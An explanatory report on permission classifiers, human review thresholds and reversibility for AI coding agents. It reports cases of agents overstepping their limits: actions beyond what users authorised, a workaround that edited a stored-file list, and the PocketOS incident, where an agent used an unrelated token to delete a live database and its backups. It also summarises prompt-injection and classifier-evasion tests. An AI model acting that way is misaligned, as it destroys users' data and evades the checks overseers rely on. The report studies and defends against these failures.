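Anthropic first tested auto mode's classifier on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and wrongly allowed 17% of the 52 oversteps.

The second stage produced most of those false allows. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. The second stage cut the false blocks from about 850 to about 40, but it also released roughly one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Here a model fills the role of the reviewer who overrules correct alarms in the fuller version of the pass-through formula. For actions that nobody can undo, an organisation might reasonably prefer the first stage's answer and accept the extra blocks.

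In the cases it missed, the classifier usually recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The 17% is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a classifier to detect.

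OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in a test of synthetic cases. It approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues compared its decisions with users' approvals, so they counted a refusal as friction even where the user had approved a bad command by habit. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. These companies send different shares of their agents' actions to review, so the percentages do not show whose model is stricter.

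### What 1,053 testers caught

In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison between people and the classifier. It hired 1,053 professional software testers through a research vendor and gave them a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89.0%).

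Anthropic also gives the overlap, from which the other cells follow:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands and the testers approved 110 of those, so h, the reviewer's miss rate on the model's misses, was 0.95. If a command ran only when both the classifier and the tester approved it, together they would stop 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, which would raise detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. Every user would have to answer every prompt to gain that roughly half a percentage point. Letting people release commands that the classifier blocks would be much worse if they approved them as readily as these testers did, because only the 137 commands that both had blocked would stay blocked. People who saw a warning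 from the classifier would presumably be more careful.

Bad cases were much rarer here than in the experiments on doctors and online workers, since each tester met a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline probably reflects approval fatigue, but it compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

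There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% figure to working programmers. Anthropic, which reported the result, sells the product that performed better. The testers were not working on their own projects and a bad approval could not harm them, whereas someone whose own database is at risk may read more closely. The commands were also obviously dangerous, which favors a classifier with written rules against such commands. A reviewer who blocked every command would score 100%, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier each blocked in the experiment.

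The claim that the classifier beats a typical user on obvious dangers looks fairly safe from these objections. To match the classifier, programmers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, and it would be surprising if working on their own projects made that much difference. The claim that a user adds almost nothing to the classifier is much weaker, because it rests on 6 commands out of 116. If programmers who knew their own systems caught half of what the classifier missed, having them review commands too would halve the remaining harm.

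Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems also flagged. If they flagged 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 in every 1,000 auto mode sessions, such actions would occur in 0.63 per 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 per 1,000 auto mode sessions, so manual approval would have the lower rate. Users also choose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may involve different tasks.

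Outside firms tested auto mode against attacks. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so the agents resisted nearly all of them without help from the gate. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks aimed at the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

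### From an option to the default

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on one business plan, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The company said at the time that it was for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, and that for someone who approves every action carefully it was "arguably a regression". In August, citing the tester study among other evidence, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans.

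By December 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds that, as of mid-November, this was true on every plan. Unattended runs, programs built with Anthropic's developer kit and the configuration for US health data still start in manual mode. No mode automatically approves commands that Claude Code recognises as deleting critical folders, although users who have turned off all other checks can also turn off the prompt for these commands.

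A default applies to careful and careless users alike, and the 13.6% average does not show how many testers were careful. A programmer who reads each command may lose something by accepting the default. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### When the danger depends on what the user meant

An independent test produced a far worse figure, a false allow rate of 81.0%. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 deliberately vague requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old files. They placed similar items that belonged to other people next to the user's own. Claude Code attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 and blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate actions.

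The classifier never checked 51 of those 115 actions, because they were edits to files in the project folder. When Claude Code could not find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the list of stored files to remove the entry. Auto mode exempts such edits because version control can reverse them, which is reasonable for source code but less so for a file that a live system reads. The version of Claude Code that *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested in the autumn still had this exemption. The classifier allowed 64 of the 91 actions it did check, or 70.3%.

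The rest of the gap between 17% and 81% comes mainly from the choice of cases. In Anthropic's 52 cases, someone had recognized that the action was wrong. Ji and colleagues tested the boundary of what the user had permitted, where the right and wrong commands can differ by a few characters in a name. They present their result as a stress test that does not contradict Anthropic's figure, and neither number predicts the error rate in ordinary work.

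In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain why these cases are so hard. In November they ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on a third agent, Qwen Code. The reviewing models allowed 54%, 93% and 80% of the unauthorised actions put to them. But 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of any earlier command. For example, a request might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, while the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own, a rule the reviewer could only have guessed.

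Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, and had the reviewing models judge the same actions again:

| | False allows, original request | False allows, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

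Both kinds of error fell, which adjusting a model's caution cannot normally achieve. The agents also behaved better. None of the three attempted an unauthorised action when they redid all 128 tasks with the limits stated. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) similarly reports that removing the stated limits from the request raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%.

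The figures for Claude Code come from only 24 unauthorised actions. Under the original requests, its classifier allowed 13 of them on the first run, 10 on the second and 16 on the third. A single run of such a small test can therefore make a gate look considerably better or worse than it is.

Stronger reviewing models allowed slightly more of the unauthorised actions in Codex and Qwen Code. In Claude Code, a stronger model appeared to do better, but false allows fell from 10 to 1 only because it refused to answer whenever it reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats no answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

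Codex's remaining errors have a different cause. In one run with the limits stated, its reviewer rated 30 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. Its written reasons for 15 of those approvals mentioned that the action was reversible or small. A reviewer that weighs reversibility against permission will let an agent delete a colleague's files if it judges that the colleague can recover them.

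These cases also show a limit of the tester study. A command to cancel job 4819 looks the same whether the job belongs to the user or to a colleague, and the user may be the only one who knows which job they meant. The hired testers had no projects of their own, so they had no such knowledge. The study tested people on dangers that anyone could recognise, which a classifier detects well, and left out cases where the user has information the classifier lacks.

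### Reviewing the plan instead of each command

Permission prompts make poor use of that information, because each one covers a single command. Claude Code can also propose a plan for a whole task and wait for approval. Users reject 39% of those plans and 3% of single prompts, so they must at least be reading the plans. Part of the difference must come from the plans themselves, since a plan can be unsuitable without being dangerous, while most single commands are fine.

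A plan can also state the limits that the reviewing models needed. The user could confirm once that the agent may delete only the user's own files in the test environment, and a classifier could enforce that limit on every later command. Organisations can set some standing limits in advance. By default, the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode trusts only the project folder and the project's linked repositories, but administrators can list what else belongs to the company.

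Yang and colleagues took their limits from the benchmark's answer key, so the sentences stating them were always complete and correct. Real users will forget things, and the experiment did not test partial or wrong limits. It also did not measure how often an agent would have to stop and ask. Users who had to approve fifty plans a day might start approving those without reading them too.

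## Setting the threshold for escalation to a person

Claude Code's auto mode asks the user after a run of blocked commands, however risky each one is. A gate can also decide case by case, using the model's estimate of how likely each case is to be harmful. It allows cases with a low probability, blocks cases with a high one and *escalates* those in between, meaning it sends them to a person instead of deciding automatically. The right cut-offs depend on how bad each kind of error is, how much time and money a review takes and how much harm the reviewer misses.

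### The cheapest of three options

Suppose a bank's model gives a payment a probability p of being fraudulent. Allowing a fraudulent payment costs the bank L, and blocking an honest one costs B. Asking a person to check costs R, which covers wages and delay. The reviewer misses a share m of the fraudulent payments and, to keep the example simple, never blocks an honest one. (This m is not the one in the earlier formula for false blocks.) The expected costs are:

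allow: p × L

block: (1 − p) × B

review: R + m × p × L

The bank should pick the option with the lowest expected cost. Review is cheaper than allowing when p is above R / [L × (1 − m)], and cheaper than blocking when p is below (B − R) / (m × L + B).

Suppose approving a fraudulent payment costs 1,000 (L), blocking a legitimate one costs 50 (B), and a review costs 5 (R). If the reviewer catches every fraud, payments should go to review when the probability of fraud, p, is between 0.005 and 0.9. The software testers in Anthropic's study approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands they saw. If the reviewer approves frauds at that rate, the range shrinks to about 0.037 to 0.049.

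| Probability of fraud | Allow | Block | Review, nothing missed | Review, 86.4% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 50 | 5 | 5.9 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 49 | 5 | 22.3 |
| 0.045 | 45 | 47.8 | 5 | 43.9 |
| 0.30 | 300 | 35 | 5 | 264 |
| 0.95 | 950 | 2.5 | 5 | 826 |

Pairing the wide range with the poor reviewer is dangerous because a payment with a 30% chance of fraud costs 35 if the gate blocks it but 264 if that reviewer decides. Even inside the narrow range, the poor reviewer saves at most about 1.5 per payment, compared with nearly 43 for the perfect one. If m exceeds 1 − R/B − R/L, which is 0.895 here, no payment is worth escalating.

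Reviewers also block some honest payments, which makes escalation less worthwhile for low-risk cases. If a reviewer catches every fraud but stops one honest payment in ten, the cut-off for escalation should be about 0.01, twice the original.

Researchers call a model's option to decline a decision the *reject option*. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to C. K. Chow's work in 1957, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version, published as *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two classes. If every error costs 1 and every rejection costs c, the model should decide only when p is below c or above 1 − c. The bank's formulas give the same rule when L and B are both 1, R is c and m is 0. Chow's rule assigns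 the same cost to every rejected case, whatever happens to it next. The bank's formulas add the term m × p × L for the harm that a fallible reviewer lets through, and in the bank's example this term removes nearly the whole range of p in which cases would go to a reviewer.

### When one of the errors is permanent

Irreversibility affects both L and B. A payment that the bank can recall the next day has a lower L than one it can never recover. L also varies from case to case, because the loss from a fraudulent payment is roughly the amount of the payment. With a perfect reviewer, a payment of 100 is worth checking once p reaches 0.05, and a payment of 20,000 once p reaches 0.00025. A single cut-off for all payments would waste reviewers' time on the small ones and let too many of the large ones through.

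Higher stakes do not always justify more review. If L rises tenfold to 10,000, the perfect reviewer should see every payment with a risk of 0.0005 or more, so many more cases go to a person. The reviewer who misses 86.4% should see only payments with a risk between about 0.0037 and 0.0052, and the gate should block everything above that. Blocking the most dangerous cases is cheaper than sending them to a reviewer who misses most of the danger, although organisations often put a person in charge of those decisions.

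In other workflows, such as emergency rent payments, wrongly blocking is the permanent error. The agency can usually reclaim money it paid to an ineligible applicant, but a wrongly refused applicant may lose their home. If L is 50 and B is 1,000, the gate should allow any application with less than a 10% chance of being ineligible. With a perfect reviewer, it should refuse an application without sending it to a person only when that chance is above 99.5%.

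The agency doesn't bear the losses from the eviction, however. An organisation that counts only its own losses will set B too low wherever a wrong refusal harms applicants, patients or customers. If it then follows the formula, it will block people who should have had a review.

### What the model's probability has to mean

The rule works only if p is accurate. A model is *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that about 2% of the payments it marks 0.02 turn out to be fraudulent. Language models are often poorly calibrated. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested six open-weight models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. Their average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. They were most overconfident on the tasks where they made the most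 errors.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer the best rule when the probabilities contain errors. These errors matter only when they move a payment across a threshold. If the bank blocks everything above 0.9, estimating 0.93 for a payment whose true probability is 0.99 doesn't change the outcome. But when a payment's probability is near 0.005, an error can put it on the wrong side of the threshold.

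The usual summary measure, *expected calibration error*, may not reveal that kind of error. It groups cases by their stated probability and averages the gap between the stated and observed rates. Suppose a model assigns a fraud probability of 0.002 to payments whose true fraud rate is 0.02. The bank allows all of them, though their fraud rate is four times the threshold for review, yet the gap is only 0.018. A model could make errors of this size throughout the low range and still have an excellent calibration score.

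A change in the base rate also spoils calibration. If fraud rises from 2% to 10% of payments but looks the same as before, a payment that the model scores at 0.004 now has a true fraud probability of about 0.02. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) reports a version of this problem with judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. Saka, of the legal AI company JudicialMind, had language models score each paragraph of a case and combined the scores with formulas. One formula assumed a violation rate of about 90%, as in the training cases. On a test sample in which only half the cases were violations, its calibration error rose from about 0.16 to 0.46. A plain average of the same scores showed no such increase.

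### Thresholds with a bounded error rate

An organisation that doubts its model's probabilities can still use them to rank cases. In *selective prediction*, a model answers when its confidence passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. *Conformal risk control* uses cases with known answers to choose the threshold, so that the error rate among the model's answers stays below a target. Much of the 2026 work on this is about *LLM judges*, language models that grade other models' answers and can abstain when unsure.

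Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, set the threshold as follows:

1. Collect cases with known answers, and record the judge's verdict and its uncertainty on each.
2. For each possible threshold, count the verdicts it would accept and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit on the true error rate. They use the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact calculation for proportions.
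4. Choose the loosest threshold at which this limit is within the target, provided it is also within the target at every stricter threshold.

Suppose a threshold accepts 200 verdicts, of which 10 are wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but the 95% upper confidence limit is about 8.3%, so the threshold meets a 10% target but not a 5% one. Setting a threshold by hand, or tuning it until the observed rate looks right, leaves out this margin and doesn't guarantee that the true error rate meets the target.

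*SCOPE* (2026) uses a different kind of guarantee for a judge that picks the better of two answers. With a 10% target error rate, each correct verdict the threshold accepts in the labelled set adds 0.1 to a score, each wrong one subtracts 0.9, and the total must be at least 1. A threshold that accepts 100 verdicts can therefore include at most nine errors. In tests, between 9.7% and 9.9% of accepted verdicts were wrong. But this guarantee holds on average over many sets of labelled cases. For a single set with nine errors in 100, the Clopper–Pearson limit on the error rate is about 15%. An organisation that will set its threshold once and then use it to make irreversible decisions should prefer the stricter method.

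A lower target means more escalation. The following figures from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* show the share of answers that one judge, Qwen3-14B, was able to grade on two sets of questions:

| Target error rate | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 86% |
| 15% | 98% | 64% |
| 10% | 78% | 26% |
| 5% | 21% | 2% |

These figures already include a second attempt, in which a judge with low confidence searches the web and grades the answer again before it abstains. For a smaller judge on another set of questions, searching raised the share of answers it graded from 7% to 82% at a 20% target. Gathering more evidence may be a better first response to uncertainty than calling a person, though the search lowered the judge's confidence in 14% to 29% of cases.

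Kotte gives a quick way to tell whether a target error rate is realistic. If a model is wrong on a share μ of cases and the target is α, it must abstain on at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of them. A model with a 24% error rate and a 10% target must abstain on at least 15.6% of cases. This minimum assumes the model abstains only on cases it would have got completely wrong, so real systems will need to escalate more.

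All these methods work better when higher confidence means fewer errors. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that this relationship weakens as a judge chooses among more candidates. They measured how often a stricter threshold reduced agreement with people, on a scale where 0 means never and about 0.5 means the ordering is random. For one large model choosing the best summary, the figure rose from 0.14 with five candidates to 0.34 with twenty. When the judge made a shortlist before choosing, the figure stayed at 0.08 or below. The problem should be smaller for a gate that only allows or blocks than for a model that sorts cases into dozens of categories.

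Anyone applying these guarantees to a gate also needs to check which error rate they limit. If 2% of payments are fraudulent, a gate that allows every payment is wrong only 2% of the time, so it meets a 5% target while stopping no fraud. The bank needs a separate limit on the share of allowed payments that are fraudulent. With the costs above, that limit would be 0.5%, far below the 5% to 25% that the studies of judges used. To show with 95% confidence that the gate meets this limit, the bank would need about 600 labelled payments that the gate had allowed, none of them fraudulent.

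Saka set separate limits for each outcome in the human rights cases. The tuned system was right on 96.8% of the cases it decided itself, and it sent 96.3% of its would-be errors to a person. For the untuned system, the figures were 85.9% and 72.1%. Only 0.5% of all cases were both automated and wrong, which, combined with the 96.8% accuracy, implies that the tuned system decided about one case in six. Lawyers would have to read the rest, most of which the system would have got right.

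### When the cases change

These guarantees assume *exchangeability*, which roughly means that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another where the model's overall error rate exceeded the target. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. A method that adjusts the threshold as results come in did no better on these sudden changes, although it helped with gradual ones. A monitor given the outcome of every case correctly certified none of the 16. Few gates could use such a monitor because, for example, a bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent.

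Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested two small language models that choose from a list of options, such as possible topics for a customer's message. They certified thresholds to keep the error rate at or below 10%, then changed the cases in nine ways and tested each change three times. With a threshold on the model's top probability, the error rate exceeded 10% in 15 of the 27 tests for the smaller model and 5 of 27 for the larger. With a threshold on a score that also used the number of options and the gap between the two most likely ones, it exceeded 10% in 5 tests for the smaller model and 3 for the larger.

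Some changes make any threshold unreliable. On two of the new tasks, Saeed and colleagues found that 30% to 60% of the smaller model's decisions were wrong even among the 5% it was most confident in. When they removed the correct option from the list, so that every answer was wrong, their full system abstained only about 40% of the time. They write that "no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts".

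*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject a case, which help to explain these failures. *Ambiguity rejection* is for cases where the evidence supports both answers, and *novelty rejection* is for cases unlike anything in the training data. A cut-off on p handles ambiguity well, but a model can give a very confident score to a kind of fraud that was absent from its training data. A gate therefore needs a separate test for unfamiliar cases.

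It also needs to watch for changes in the stream as a whole. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of decisions in each window of 50 cases with the usual mix. This test caught 95% to 99% of changes in how common each category was. Monitors that tracked the model's confidence or the input text missed these changes. A bank could similarly track the shares of payments that its gate allows, escalates and blocks. If those shares change, it should lower the cut-off for escalation until it has labelled enough recent payments to set a new one.

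The guarantee can hold despite some changes. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their judges' web searches three months later, the results had changed substantially, but the error rate stayed below the target with the old thresholds. The questions and answers were the same, though, and the new pages were about as useful as the old ones. Fraudsters who change their methods to get past a gate create a much harder problem.

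### When there are more cases than reviewers

The cost formula assumes that a reviewer is always available. If 3,000 payments a day fall in the escalation range and the bank's staff can check only 1,000, the bank has to choose which ones they check, and the obvious choice is to start with the riskiest.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, compared two ways of choosing which answers to send to a reviewer. They built a set of 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. One method ranked answers by the risk of error. The other ranked them by *review value*, which is the risk multiplied by how easily a reviewer could correct the error and by how serious it is, then divided by the cost of the review.

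| | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers left unreviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers left uncorrected | 88.1% | 71.6% |

Nearly all of the 144 reviews in each queue went to wrong answers. But only about 43 of the wrong answers in the first queue could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 102 in the second, the review-value queue. The review-value queue favoured errors that were easy to correct. It included nearly all the wrong numbers but, in a detailed breakdown of one run, none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of the evidence. When Park and colleagues weighted the remaining errors by seriousness, the review-value queue did worse than the first.

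Their measure also fits a gate only loosely, because it assigns no value to stopping a wrong answer that the reviewer cannot correct. A reviewer at a gate can block a harmful case without correcting it, but must first recognise the harm. The chance of catching the harm, 1 − m, should therefore replace ease of correction. The value of m will differ between types of case, as it did for the workers checking greenhouse gas figures. Escalating a risky case that the reviewer can't judge is a poor use of the reviewer's time.

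The value of a review also depends on what the gate would do without the reviewer. Park and colleagues assume that unreviewed answers go straight to users. The bank's gate can either allow a payment or block it, so a perfect reviewer saves the cost of the cheaper option minus the cost of the review. If a payment has a 60% chance of fraud, the cheaper option is to block it, which costs 20, so a review costing 5 saves 15. Blocking is also cheaper when the chance is 5%, but it costs 47.5, so the review saves 42.5. Reviewing the less risky payment is almost three times as valuable because blocking it is more likely to be a mistake.

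When the queue is full, each review costs the bank more because checking one payment means leaving another unchecked. The bank can account for this by raising R in the formula until its staff can handle the number of escalated cases. With a perfect reviewer, raising R to 20 narrows the escalation range from 0.005–0.9 to 0.02–0.6, and raising it to 40 narrows the range to 0.04–0.2. Payments below the new range go through, and those above it stay blocked.

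Without such a rule, cases will be handled in some unplanned way when the queue fills. If overflow cases go through automatically, an attacker can fill the queue with suspicious-looking payments and then send the fraudulent ones. If they wait, the delay acts as a block, which may be harmless for a software update but not for a prescription. If managers tell reviewers to work faster, m rises and the range worth escalating shrinks further. Hiring more reviewers would allow a wider range to be covered, but most of the added cases will be harmless, and people are worse at spotting rare problems.

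### Which cases people should decide

So far the cut-offs have come from assumed values of m. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured how well people performed at each level of the model's confidence, then tested the resulting rule on new participants. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates against known answers. Participants, unlike GPT-4o, could search the web.

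In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing GPT-4o's probability for each one. When the probability was near 0.5, they were right 62% of the time, well above the 50% GPT-4o would have achieved alone. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than if they had followed GPT-4o. The best rule was therefore to automate the decision in those cases and leave the rest to people.

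The second stage compared ways of dividing the work:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

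Dividing the cases between the AI and people helped more than showing people the AI's probability for each case. Once the AI had taken the confident cases, showing people its probability for the rest added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. An organisation that hides the AI's output to keep its reviewers independent may therefore lose very little. But where a person must make every decision, showing the probability added 3.4 points.

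People did worse when the AI was confident partly because they made less effort. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was undecided. The larger problem was overconfidence in their own conclusions. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting it would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weight the AI's probability properly would add only 0.1. These participants were amateurs. An earlier study found the opposite pattern in radiologists, who judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight.

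An organisation shouldn't copy the range from 0.33 to 0.69 into its own gate, because the experiment treated both kinds of error as equally costly, as Chow's rule does, and didn't count the cost of people's time. Under the experiment's rule, the AI accepts a statement that has a 30% chance of being false, which would lose the bank in the example a great deal of money. An organisation can still use the same method if it measures how its own reviewers perform at each level of the model's confidence and applies its own costs.

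The range matters less when the model is better. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, replaced GPT-4o. The share of statements left to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over full automation would fall from 2.3 points to 0.4. If a person had to decide every statement while seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall from 86.4% to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people respond to a given probability the same way whichever model produced it, because no one tested people working with Sol. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 were faults in the answer key.

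On those estimates, people would review about 20 statements for each extra correct answer with GPT-4o and about 35 with Sol, the better model. At the bank's cost of 5 per review, escalating Sol's cases would be worthwhile only if an average error cost more than about 175.

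## Whether and how long a decision can be undone

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes how it happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when a login credential didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single command, which deleted the volume and the backups in nine seconds.

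The agent deleted the volume through Railway's programming interface (API). Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab acknowledges in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the API deleted volumes immediately and offered no way to undo it. The same mistake on Railway's website would not have been an emergency, because users had 48 hours to undo a deletion there.

Crane told Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later still did not know whether anyone could recover the data. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Three days after the deletion, Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent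 that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The backups had only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups. Railway had therefore been able to reverse the deletion all along, though PocketOS could not do so itself. The makers of a television series may not get their work back. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent wiped the finished season and the show cannot air.

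Railway now holds all deletions for 48 hours, including those made through the API. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, by Abdelwahab, describes the process. Railway schedules the deletion, emails the customer's administrators, and destroys the data only if it receives no signal to cancel. In the article's code, however, a deletion runs at once if the request lacks the delay setting or doesn't identify the user, so the delay doesn't protect customers from a caller that doesn't know to request it.

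*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) argues that the cost of reversing an agent's action depends on the tools it used, not on how good the model is. A better model cannot recall a delivered email. The only ways to reduce these costs are to change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel, or to delay the irreversible steps. The proof follows almost directly from the paper's definitions, but the PocketOS case fits the conclusion well. A better model would still help by making fewer mistakes that need reversing.

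### Five classes of reversibility

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose that software label each action an agent can take with one of five classes. They drafted labels for 536 tools on 20 servers that connect AI agents to other software. The right-hand column shows how many tools they put in each class.

| Class | What it means | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 333 |
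| R1, restorable | Someone can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | No one can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | 115 |

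An action counts as restorable only if it meets three conditions: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever is acting already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition because only Railway's staff could restore the data. By Saturday it arguably also failed the third, since rental firms were already working around the missing bookings.

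The token also let the agent delete data that PocketOS had no power to restore. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete volumes. Abdelwahab says that Railway offered narrower tokens, but concedes that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required.

More than half of the 203 tools that change something are in R4, and only 15% are in R1, the one class in which an agent may change something without asking. These figures describe one collection of tools and don't measure how often agents use each of them. The labels are also uncertain. Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, and agreed with the draft on 75. Sufi moved 67 of the other 73 to a stricter class. The disagreement was greatest over R1, which contained 31 of the reviewed tools in the draft but only 2 in Sufi's ratings.

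The 51% match is not an accuracy rate, because a single co-author working from an AI's suggestions is not an independent check. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who would carry out the recovery and whether outsiders would see the change. But if the people who wrote the definitions can't settle which actions are restorable, a company should test whether it can undo an action before relying on its label.

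Tool makers already attach simpler hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from their own draft label for 118. For 61 of those, the difference would change whether the agent had to ask. If the draft labels are right, the hints were too lenient for 20 of the 61 tools and too strict for the other 41.

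They also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an agent to see where different policies would have paused for approval. Attackers had achieved their goal in 47 of the runs, and the researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of those. Their gate would have paused before all 29 actions. A much simpler rule, pausing before any action that changes something, would have caught 18.

The other 11 all depended on how the gate treated web browsing. Once an agent has read any data, the gate treats a visit to an unapproved web address as a possible leak, since a web request can carry data out. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reading, the gate caught 18 of 29, the same as the simple rule. The gate's advantage on this test therefore came from one rule about leaks, and grading the other actions by reversibility added nothing. The gate also would not have reduced the number of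 requests for users who approve them by habit. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times.

### Undoing a mistake without undoing later work

The same researchers tested whether the undo procedures worked. In one set of tests, an agent changed a file, a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards, and the researchers then tried three ways of reversing the agent's change.

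| After the agent's change | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if the file is otherwise unchanged | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one edits the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
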